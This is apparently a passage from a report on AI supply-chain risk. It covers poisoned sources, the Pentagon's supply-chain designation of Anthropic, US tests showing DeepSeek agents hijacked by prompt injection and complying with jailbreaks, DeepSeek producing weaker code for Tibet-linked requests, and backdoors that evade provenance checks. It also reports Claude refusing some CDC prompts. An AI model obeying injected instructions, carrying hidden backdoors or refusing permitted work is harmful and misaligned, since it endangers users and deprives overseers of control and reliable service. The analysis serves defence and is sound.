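The closest precedent for corrupted intelligence is "Curveball", the codename of an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Germans passed his reports to American analysts, who had almost no direct access to him. An American intelligence estimate relied on his story in October 2002, and Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented it to the United Nations in February 2003, weeks before the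 invasion. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that Curveball had invented the story, and that nearly all American intelligence on the mobile laboratories had come from him.

Powell received a conclusion that several layers of officials had already summarised, so he never had to judge whether Curveball was honest. The "upstream" deception that Hershkovitz describes therefore existed before AI, and it helped make the case for a war. But Curveball had to convince the officers who interviewed him, and some intelligence officers doubted him before the war, whereas a false web page only has to get past a filter or rank well in a search.

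### What AI adds

Curveball's story reached several agencies, but people had to pass it on each time. A popular AI system can give the same error to everyone who asks a related question. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). If three systems are each wrong 5 percent of the time and fail independently, all three will be wrong together once in 8,000 cases. If they all depend on the same corrupted source, they could all be wrong together once in 20 cases. The older systems may have shared sources too, so replacing them may remove less protection than this comparison suggests.

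Hershkovitz's most original point is that an analyst and a machine can share an error. An analyst who doubts an AI summary may look the subject up on Wikipedia, which the model also learned from. If both contain the same false claim, they will seem to confirm each other. Investigators have found more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in Russian and 580 in Ukrainian. In the Curveball case, too, reports that looked separate came from one man. An analyst could in principle have traced those reports back to him, but nobody can trace a claim that a model learned in training back to its source.

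Faster decisions and smaller staffs also leave fewer chances to notice a mistake. When 20 people do the work of 2,000, it is less likely that someone will remember that a building on the target list is now a school. An outdated map could cause the same mistake as a deliberate attack, and most of the remedies would be the same.

Hershkovitz warns that leaders who suspect an AI system has been poisoned may slow their decisions or stop using AI. An adversary might therefore benefit from falsely claiming to have poisoned a system.

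AI could make it easier to trace the effects of a bad source. In May 2002, American military intelligence marked another Iraqi source on the mobile laboratories as a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his earlier reports, and his claims still reached Powell's speech. An AI system that records which documents it retrieved for each answer could list everyone who had received advice based on a discredited source.

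## When the supplier is the suspected risk: Anthropic and DeepSeek

A log of retrieved documents can help expose a bad source, but it won't reassure a customer who distrusts the company that built the AI system. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, though it had used the American company's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's own control over what Claude will do. Nobody had broken into the company or poisoned its data. Tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek raise the related question of whether the values a developer trains into a model can harm customers even if the developer means no harm.

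### Crypto AG and Kaspersky

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it, as *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020. The agencies had the machines' ciphers weakened so that their codebreakers could read the customers' messages. The machines still encrypted and decrypted correctly, so customers had little reason to suspect anything.

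Most of the staff did not know either. Iran arrested one salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the CIA's role. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they suspected the company had ties to the West.

American officials acted against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, without publishing proof of sabotage. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and may send suspicious ones back to its maker. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave federal agencies 90 days to start removing Kaspersky's products. The department cited company officials' ties to Russian intelligence and Russian laws that could force the company to help. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy. Congress put a ban into law that December, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it in 2018. The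 court found it enough that the company could do serious damage and that a hostile government could compel it to.

### What Anthropic asked for and the Pentagon refused

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic grew out of talks in autumn 2025 about offering Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping its existing bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire on it by itself.

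Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed. The Pentagon maintained that the military, not a contractor, decides which lawful operations to carry out.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed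 the formal determination on 3 March.

In the supporting memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked that operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the complaint was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

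In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute gave a simpler version of the government's case, arguing that a military that depends on a supplier's AI faces uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over the AI's lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws. The older one followed a 2010 Senate report that warned that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, defines supply-chain risk more broadly. Congress passed it in 2018, the year after the Kaspersky ban.

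| | Older law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or to "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling in 2026 | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, 2 to 1 |
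| Did officials punish protected speech? | Yes | No |

In California, Lin found that the government's whole rationale was Michael's four-page memo, the main part of which it had since abandoned. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model running on Pentagon systems. A deployed model does not change by itself, so to update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

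The only remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, and officials had based it largely on the company's statements to the press. Lin ruled that the officials had retaliated against speech protected by the First Amendment and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the older law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The morning after the determination, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing "I think we are very close here", and Lin cited this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from someone else.

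Lin's ruling did not affect the designation under the 2018 law. Only the D.C. Circuit can review that designation, and in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld it. Katsas said the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

The two courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's observation that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and had won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed, so he concluded that the cause was Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. Lin drew a different conclusion from the same history. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the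 Pentagon calling them a risk, so in her view Anthropic's public criticism prompted the Pentagon to act. Timing alone cannot show which judge is right, because Anthropic's final refusal was also a public criticism of the Pentagon's terms.

### A developer's influence as a security risk

The appeals ruling bears on AI supply chains in general because of how it interprets the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the 2018 law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without having a bad motive. Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but he wrote that the definition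 "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA calls this reading a troubling precedent.

He then applied this definition to how Anthropic makes Claude. The company trains the model to follow written principles and refuse some tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. One of these episodes sounds less serious in Lin's account. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

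The majority also responded to the evidence that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas had made the same point at the May hearing, saying everyone knew the military would need a new model within about three months and that it would be totally different.

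This is a reasonable worry for a buyer. If a model refuses a request during a battle, the commander is left without an answer, however good the reasons for the refusal. But every AI developer shapes its models through training, so the same worry applies to whichever company replaces Anthropic. The ruling does not make every AI developer a supply-chain risk, because an official must still decide that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. In this case the Pentagon could also point to a contract dispute and past refusals. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the government had an obvious milder option, which was not to buy the model.

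Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She did not address the First Amendment because she thought the law gave the Pentagon no power to act. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress's own words indicated that it had other threats in mind.

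On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until the court decides.

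### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested on what the company might do with its influence, while researchers have measured how DeepSeek's models behave. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

CAISI tested how easily prompt injection could hijack an agent. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on the American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests using a common technique for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of them and the American models with 8 percent.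 DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Neither of the first two results suggests sabotage. An agent that obeys hidden instructions will obey them from anyone, whereas someone planting a backdoor would want to be the only one who could use it. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put less effort into safety training than its American competitors. CAISI is part of a government that wants customers to choose American AI, though that does not make its measurements wrong.

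Chinese law is a more direct cause of the political slant. Since 2023, rules for public AI services have required their output to uphold "core socialist values". Training data probably contributed too, since Waight and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an American model, was more favourable to Beijing when asked in Chinese, which OpenAI is unlikely to have intended. Anyone who asks DeepSeek about Taiwan can see the slant and allow for it. A slant that affected work with no political content would be a bigger problem for customers.

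### Less secure code for Tibet

CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported evidence of such an effect in November 2025. It asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and varied only the background details, such as who the customer was or where it was based. When the request contained no politically sensitive details, 19 percent of the programs had serious security flaws. When the request was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 percent. This is an increase of 43 percent, which CrowdStrike described as almost 50 percent.

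The company ran the published model on its own machines, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not have caused the difference. In one example, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community group with an administration panel but no working login check, so anyone could access members' data. Requests for a football fan club produced much less severe flaws. When the customer was connected to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, R1 refused to write the code 45 percent of the time, often after drafting a full plan in its reasoning.

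CrowdStrike tested 50 programming tasks with 121 combinations of details and ran each task five times per combination. That gives 250 programs per combination, so the Tibet result comes to 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the ordinary rate. A gap of 20 is larger than chance would usually produce in any single combination. But among 121 combinations, a few will look unusually bad by chance, and the most striking ones are likely to be reported. The result would be more convincing if somebody repeated it with new tasks.

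CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately taught the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training R1 to follow the party line had given the model negative associations with words such as "Uyghur", and that these affected the code it wrote. Other researchers have found similar effects, called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave worse in unrelated areas.

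Earlier CrowdStrike tests, which *The Washington Post* reported that September, support an explanation of this type. DeepSeek produced flawed code for industrial control systems 22.8 percent of the time in general and 42.1 percent of the time when the stated customer was the Islamic State. Beijing has no special reason to sabotage that group's software. It is more likely that training a model to avoid a subject also makes its work worse when it doesn't refuse.

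Non-political explanations are also possible. Unusual details can distract a model from the task, and training data may contain fewer good examples of software for some places than for others. To separate these explanations from a political effect, researchers could compare Tibet with a region that is equally obscure but uncontroversial.

### Is distrust of a model's values new?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is closer to a quarrel over terms of sale than to Crypto AG. Anthropic told its customer openly which uses it would not allow. Buyers of military equipment have long accepted such conditions and sometimes regretted it. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany send Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for anti-aircraft guns, and a German manufacturer set up a production line to replace it. That condition came from a government instead of a company, but both buyers faced a restriction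 on use, and the remedy for both was to find another source.

A model's training is harder to check than a contract. The Pentagon could read Anthropic's two restrictions, but nobody, including the people who trained a model, can list everything it will refuse or do badly. Testing each version before use helps, but only for situations the testers think of. The government's final argument in California was that Anthropic might secretly train its "moral and policy judgments" into a future Claude. A customer would find such a change hard to rule out, but no evidence suggests that the company planned it, and the same argument could justify excluding any developer.

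DeepSeek's insecure code has less in common with the older cases. Some customers have been given weaker products before. In the 1990s, for example, American export rules made software companies sell weaker encryption abroad. But in that case and in Crypto AG's, somebody chose the weakness and knew what it was. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, nobody at DeepSeek chose to give Tibetan customers worse code, and perhaps nobody knew. Buyers traditionally assess a supplier by asking who owns it, which government can give it orders and whether it is honest. None of those questions would have revealed this flaw, and a trustworthy company in a friendly country could produce a similar one by accident.

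That changes what a customer has to check, but the remedies are mostly familiar. A code scanner can find a missing login check whatever caused it, and a customer can run the same request with and without the word "Tibet" and compare the results. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so a customer can run an unchanging version on its own computers. This removes the worry about Kaspersky's software, that the supplier had continuing access to the customer's files, but it doesn't change the model's built-in values. For software, the problem is therefore new only in degree. Slanted advice is harder to detect, because two differently worded summaries of a political dispute may both be defensible, and no scanner can identify the slanted one.

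## Whether existing defences carry over to AI

If most older defences carry over to AI as easily as code scanners do, the attacks they stop are mostly extensions of older problems. Official security guidance is a good place to check whether these defences carry over, because its writers had to decide which existing advice still applied and what to add.

### Official guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* in 2025 to advise organisations that build or buy AI systems. It revised the text in March 2026, and agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency, co-signed the new version.

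| Part of the supply chain | Carried over from ordinary security | Added for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Access controls, checksums, trusted sources | Test outside datasets in quarantine, filter out oddities, record every change, train on different datasets and compare the results |
| Models | Checksums, signatures, trusted sources | Use file formats that cannot run code, test behaviour, monitor inputs and outputs, prune or retrain to disrupt hidden content |
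| Software | Malware scans, component lists, minimal permissions | Almost nothing |
| Hardware | Signed drivers, separate management networks | Check the drivers and firmware of AI chips |
| Outside services | Vetting, contracts, audit rights | Restrict the supplier's use of customer data for training |

The software row covers a large amount of code. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI. Those projects depended on 11,508 packages, and the code came to about 392 million lines. Lock files and waiting periods protect these packages as well as they protect any others.

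The measures that the Australian Signals Directorate added for data and models vary in strength. Safe file formats, which store only numbers, almost completely prevent attacks that hide malicious code in model files, much as blocking macros made Word documents safer. Some other formats can hold programs as well as weights, and in February 2024 researchers found about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

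Quarantine is a weaker defence because, although it can catch malware hidden in a dataset, a false medical article does nothing suspicious on an isolated machine. Training several models on different data and comparing them might expose the article, unless the datasets all drew on the same web pages. The directorate now warns that training several models may be impractical for lower-risk systems, and for a large language model the cost would be enormous.

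The original text said that around 25 percent of organisations had been victims of data poisoning, but the revision says only "several". The vaguer wording is easier to defend because poisoning is so hard to detect that few organisations could know whether it had happened to them.

Google's position is close to Australia's. Chuvakin (2025), in *Same same but also different*, writes that existing security measures "should readily adapt to AI". He works for Google Cloud, which sells security services and wants customers to feel safe adopting AI. But he also lists three differences: AI depends on data as well as code, nobody can review a model's weights by hand, and provenance (a record of where something came from and how it changed) matters more. The third follows from the other two, because a buyer who cannot inspect a product has to rely on its history. He adds that developers often train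 models in a series of improvised steps that they do not record in any one place.

### What each kind of record proves

A buyer can use a component list, or software bill of materials, to check whether a product contains a part with a known flaw. The list does not show whether the other parts are safe, and its completeness depends on the supplier.

A digital signature shows who released a file. The publisher's software computes a checksum of the file and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the file. If it does, nobody has changed the file since the holder of the secret key signed it. Users can't tell from this check what the publisher put in the file, or whether someone had stolen the key.

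A provenance record describes how a file was made. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) compares it to the ownership history of a painting. When a project publishes an npm package with provenance, its build service supplies a short-lived token that identifies the project and the workflow, the script that builds and releases the package. Sigstore, a public signing service, checks the token, issues a certificate containing those details and enters it in a public log. Users can then trace the package to its source code and build instructions, but npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code".

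### Malicious packages with valid provenance

Attackers proved that warning right on 11 May 2026, in the campaign that also reached a package from Mistral. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, and every version carried a valid provenance record. SLSA, whose standard npm uses for these records, reconstructs the attack in *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026).

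The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. One of the project's automatic checks ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges before anyone had approved it. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the project reuses. When the genuine release workflow later loaded those files, the malicious code in them searched the machine's memory for the publishing token, found it and used it. The provenance records still listed the correct repository, workflow and branch, because the malicious code had run inside the project's own release workflow.

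SLSA's maintainers blame the build service. Level 2 of the standard, which npm's records meet, requires a project to build on a hosted service that signs the record. Level 3 also requires that builds cannot tamper with one another or reach the signing credentials, which would have blocked the attack. The maintainers have an interest in faulting how their standard was applied rather than the standard itself, but they also concede that no rule about the record can help once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted workflow. Both workflow runs that published the packages had ended in failure, so an alert on failed runs that published packages could have exposed the attack within minutes.

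Two more cases followed that summer. On 1 June, attackers took over a maintainer's account and released more than 30 Red Hat packages from temporary branches, according to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*. These packages had valid provenance too, but a customer who accepted only packages built from the main branch would presumably have rejected them.

The August attack was simpler. Sharma (2026) explains in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* that a code-generation tool's release workflow published a package whenever anyone commented "npm publish" on a proposed change. An outsider proposed malicious code and posted the comment, and ten malicious versions appeared. According to Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm*, the release carried valid provenance.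 One version was 136 times the size of its predecessor, which a basic check could have flagged.

Provenance therefore has limits in ordinary software too, but there, as a further defence, independent parties can build the same source code on their own machines and compare the results. If the build is reproducible, a poisoned cache on the original machine produces a mismatch.

### Datasets and weights

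| | Software package | Dataset | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component list | Libraries and their versions | Sources, or individual documents at much greater effort | Datasets and any earlier model, if the maker discloses them |
| Signature | Nobody changed the file after signing | The same, but documents may have been false already | The same, but the model may have learned something harmful |
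| Provenance | Source code and build steps | Where the data came from and how it changed | Which data and training program the maker reports using |
| Independent check | Rebuild and compare | Inspect the documents | Test the model's behaviour |

The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that a checksum for a signed dataset cannot reveal changes made before publication. It is more optimistic about models and suggests that developers release the components and instructions so that users can recreate a model and verify its checksum.

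Cesarano and Monperrus explain why trained weights can't be verified by repeating the training and comparing checksums. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Chips that share the work of training finish their parts in varying order, and the small rounding differences build up over millions of steps. An attacker who controls the training machines could therefore release a backdoored model with valid provenance, and nobody could expose it with this check.

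One proposal is to check training separately from the steps around it. Preparing data, converting files and compressing finished weights can give identical results each time, so outsiders could check those steps in the usual way, by repeating them and comparing the results. They would have to trust the developer only about the training. This would leave attackers fewer places to tamper, but it would not help against a page poisoned before anyone collected it, because an honest developer would produce an accurate record of a poisoned model.

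Records would still help with the cleanup. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but there was no system for tracing all of them. SolarWinds, by contrast, could list the affected versions of Orion. Records for AI models would also need enough detail, because one that names only a Common Crawl collection cannot show whether 250 particular pages survived the developer's filters.

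Pinning, which protected many LiteLLM users, carries over to AI models only in part. A company can keep using the same file if it has downloaded the model, but if it uses the model over the internet, the provider may change or retire it. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent in three months.

### How the EU describes an influence operation

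European officials have already borrowed much of their approach to propaganda from cyber security. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, publishes a yearly report on foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), which the latest edition describes as mostly legal behaviour (EEAS, 2026). Analysts break each incident into pieces of content, called observables, and the methods behind them. They store the results in STIX, a format that security firms use to exchange information about cyberattacks.

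They classify methods using DISARM, a public catalogue that numbers each technique, such as reframing information to distort it (T0076) and widening divisions in a society (T0079). These two techniques dominated the incidents that EEAS attributed to Russia in 2025, while Chinese operations more often dismissed criticism as biased (T0075).

The method would treat the Talarico video and the posts sharing it as observables. Storm-1516's usual sequence of a fabricated video, fake news sites and hired influencers is a procedure, meaning a characteristic combination of techniques. Analysts group incidents with the same habits and infrastructure into an "information manipulation set", which lets them track an operation before they know who runs it. This is useful because 65 percent of the 540 incidents in the report have no confirmed author.

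The same vocabulary can describe an attack on chatbots. The EEAS lists LLM grooming among AI-related methods and suspects the Pravda network of it. The EEAS found AI use in 147 incidents in 2025, up from 41 the year before, though its sample reflects what its analysts chose to monitor. X accounted for 88 percent of the observables, partly because its data is easier to obtain. The EEAS often treats low engagement as a sign of low impact, but engagement is a poor measure of impact for pages written for crawlers. For those pages, analysts would need to count how often chatbots use them.

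### Takedowns, labels and fact-checks

The EEAS recommends sanctions, law enforcement, platform regulation and building public resilience. These measures are meant to make influence operations harder to run by targeting the money, servers, accounts and audiences they rely on, and none is designed for chatbots or training data.

Deleting a fake account cuts it off from its followers, but the Pravda network has few followers. Sanctions could do more because they can deny an operation hosting and domain names. The EU has sanctioned TigerWeb, which runs the network, but NewsGuard still found chatbots citing the network's sites in 2026. Even if a host took the sites offline, copies would remain in Common Crawl, where anyone training a model could use them.

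Labels have a different problem because platforms usually display warnings such as "state-controlled media" beside a post, where a crawler that collects only the text may miss them. Search pages similarly cut the attribution from *Newsweek*'s headline about Antifa. A developer could attach a label to each retrieved passage, but readers would benefit only if the model included the warning in its answer.

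Fact-checks may work better on chatbots than on people. Someone who believes a false story may never see the correction, whereas a chatbot can search for one every time a user asks about the story. The chatbot still needs a correction to find, which was the difficulty on the first day of the Talarico story. Fact-checkers who block AI crawlers may also keep their work out of chatbots' answers.

Building public resilience also has an equivalent for AI. Governments try to teach millions of people to question sources, whereas a developer can reach all of a model's users by training the model to be cautious about thinly sourced claims.

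### Filtering and blocking

Developers can also keep propaganda away from a model altogether. Tilde tried to do this by filtering text before training, but its approach had drawbacks. Bergmanis and colleagues relied partly on bans by bodies such as Latvia's media regulator, then removed whole topics from the Russian text but not from other languages. The benchmarks they used to compare the model with its rivals test grammar, reading and general knowledge, so they cannot show whether the filter made the model's political answers more accurate or only closer to Latvian views.

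Blacklists also miss propaganda that has spread to other websites. Most of the Chinese state media text that Waight and colleagues traced had spread this way. To remove it, developers would have to judge documents by their content, and they can use the same technique to remove dissent. China's rules on "core socialist values" give its developers a reason to do so.

Blocking a source at retrieval takes fewer resources and is easier to reverse, but a complete block would fail users such as a journalist who might need to know what RT reported. A developer could instead let the model cite such a source as evidence of what a government claims, but not as evidence that the claim is true.

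Someone still has to write the list of excluded domains, but governments have political interests, and ratings companies such as NewsGuard have commercial ones and face accusations of bias. Categories that look neutral can also shift. A rule against state-controlled media would have begun to exclude Voice of America once the monitoring project behind Li and colleagues' data reclassified the broadcaster's parent agency. Publishing the list with the reasons for each entry would let outsiders challenge these decisions, but propagandists would also learn which domains to abandon.
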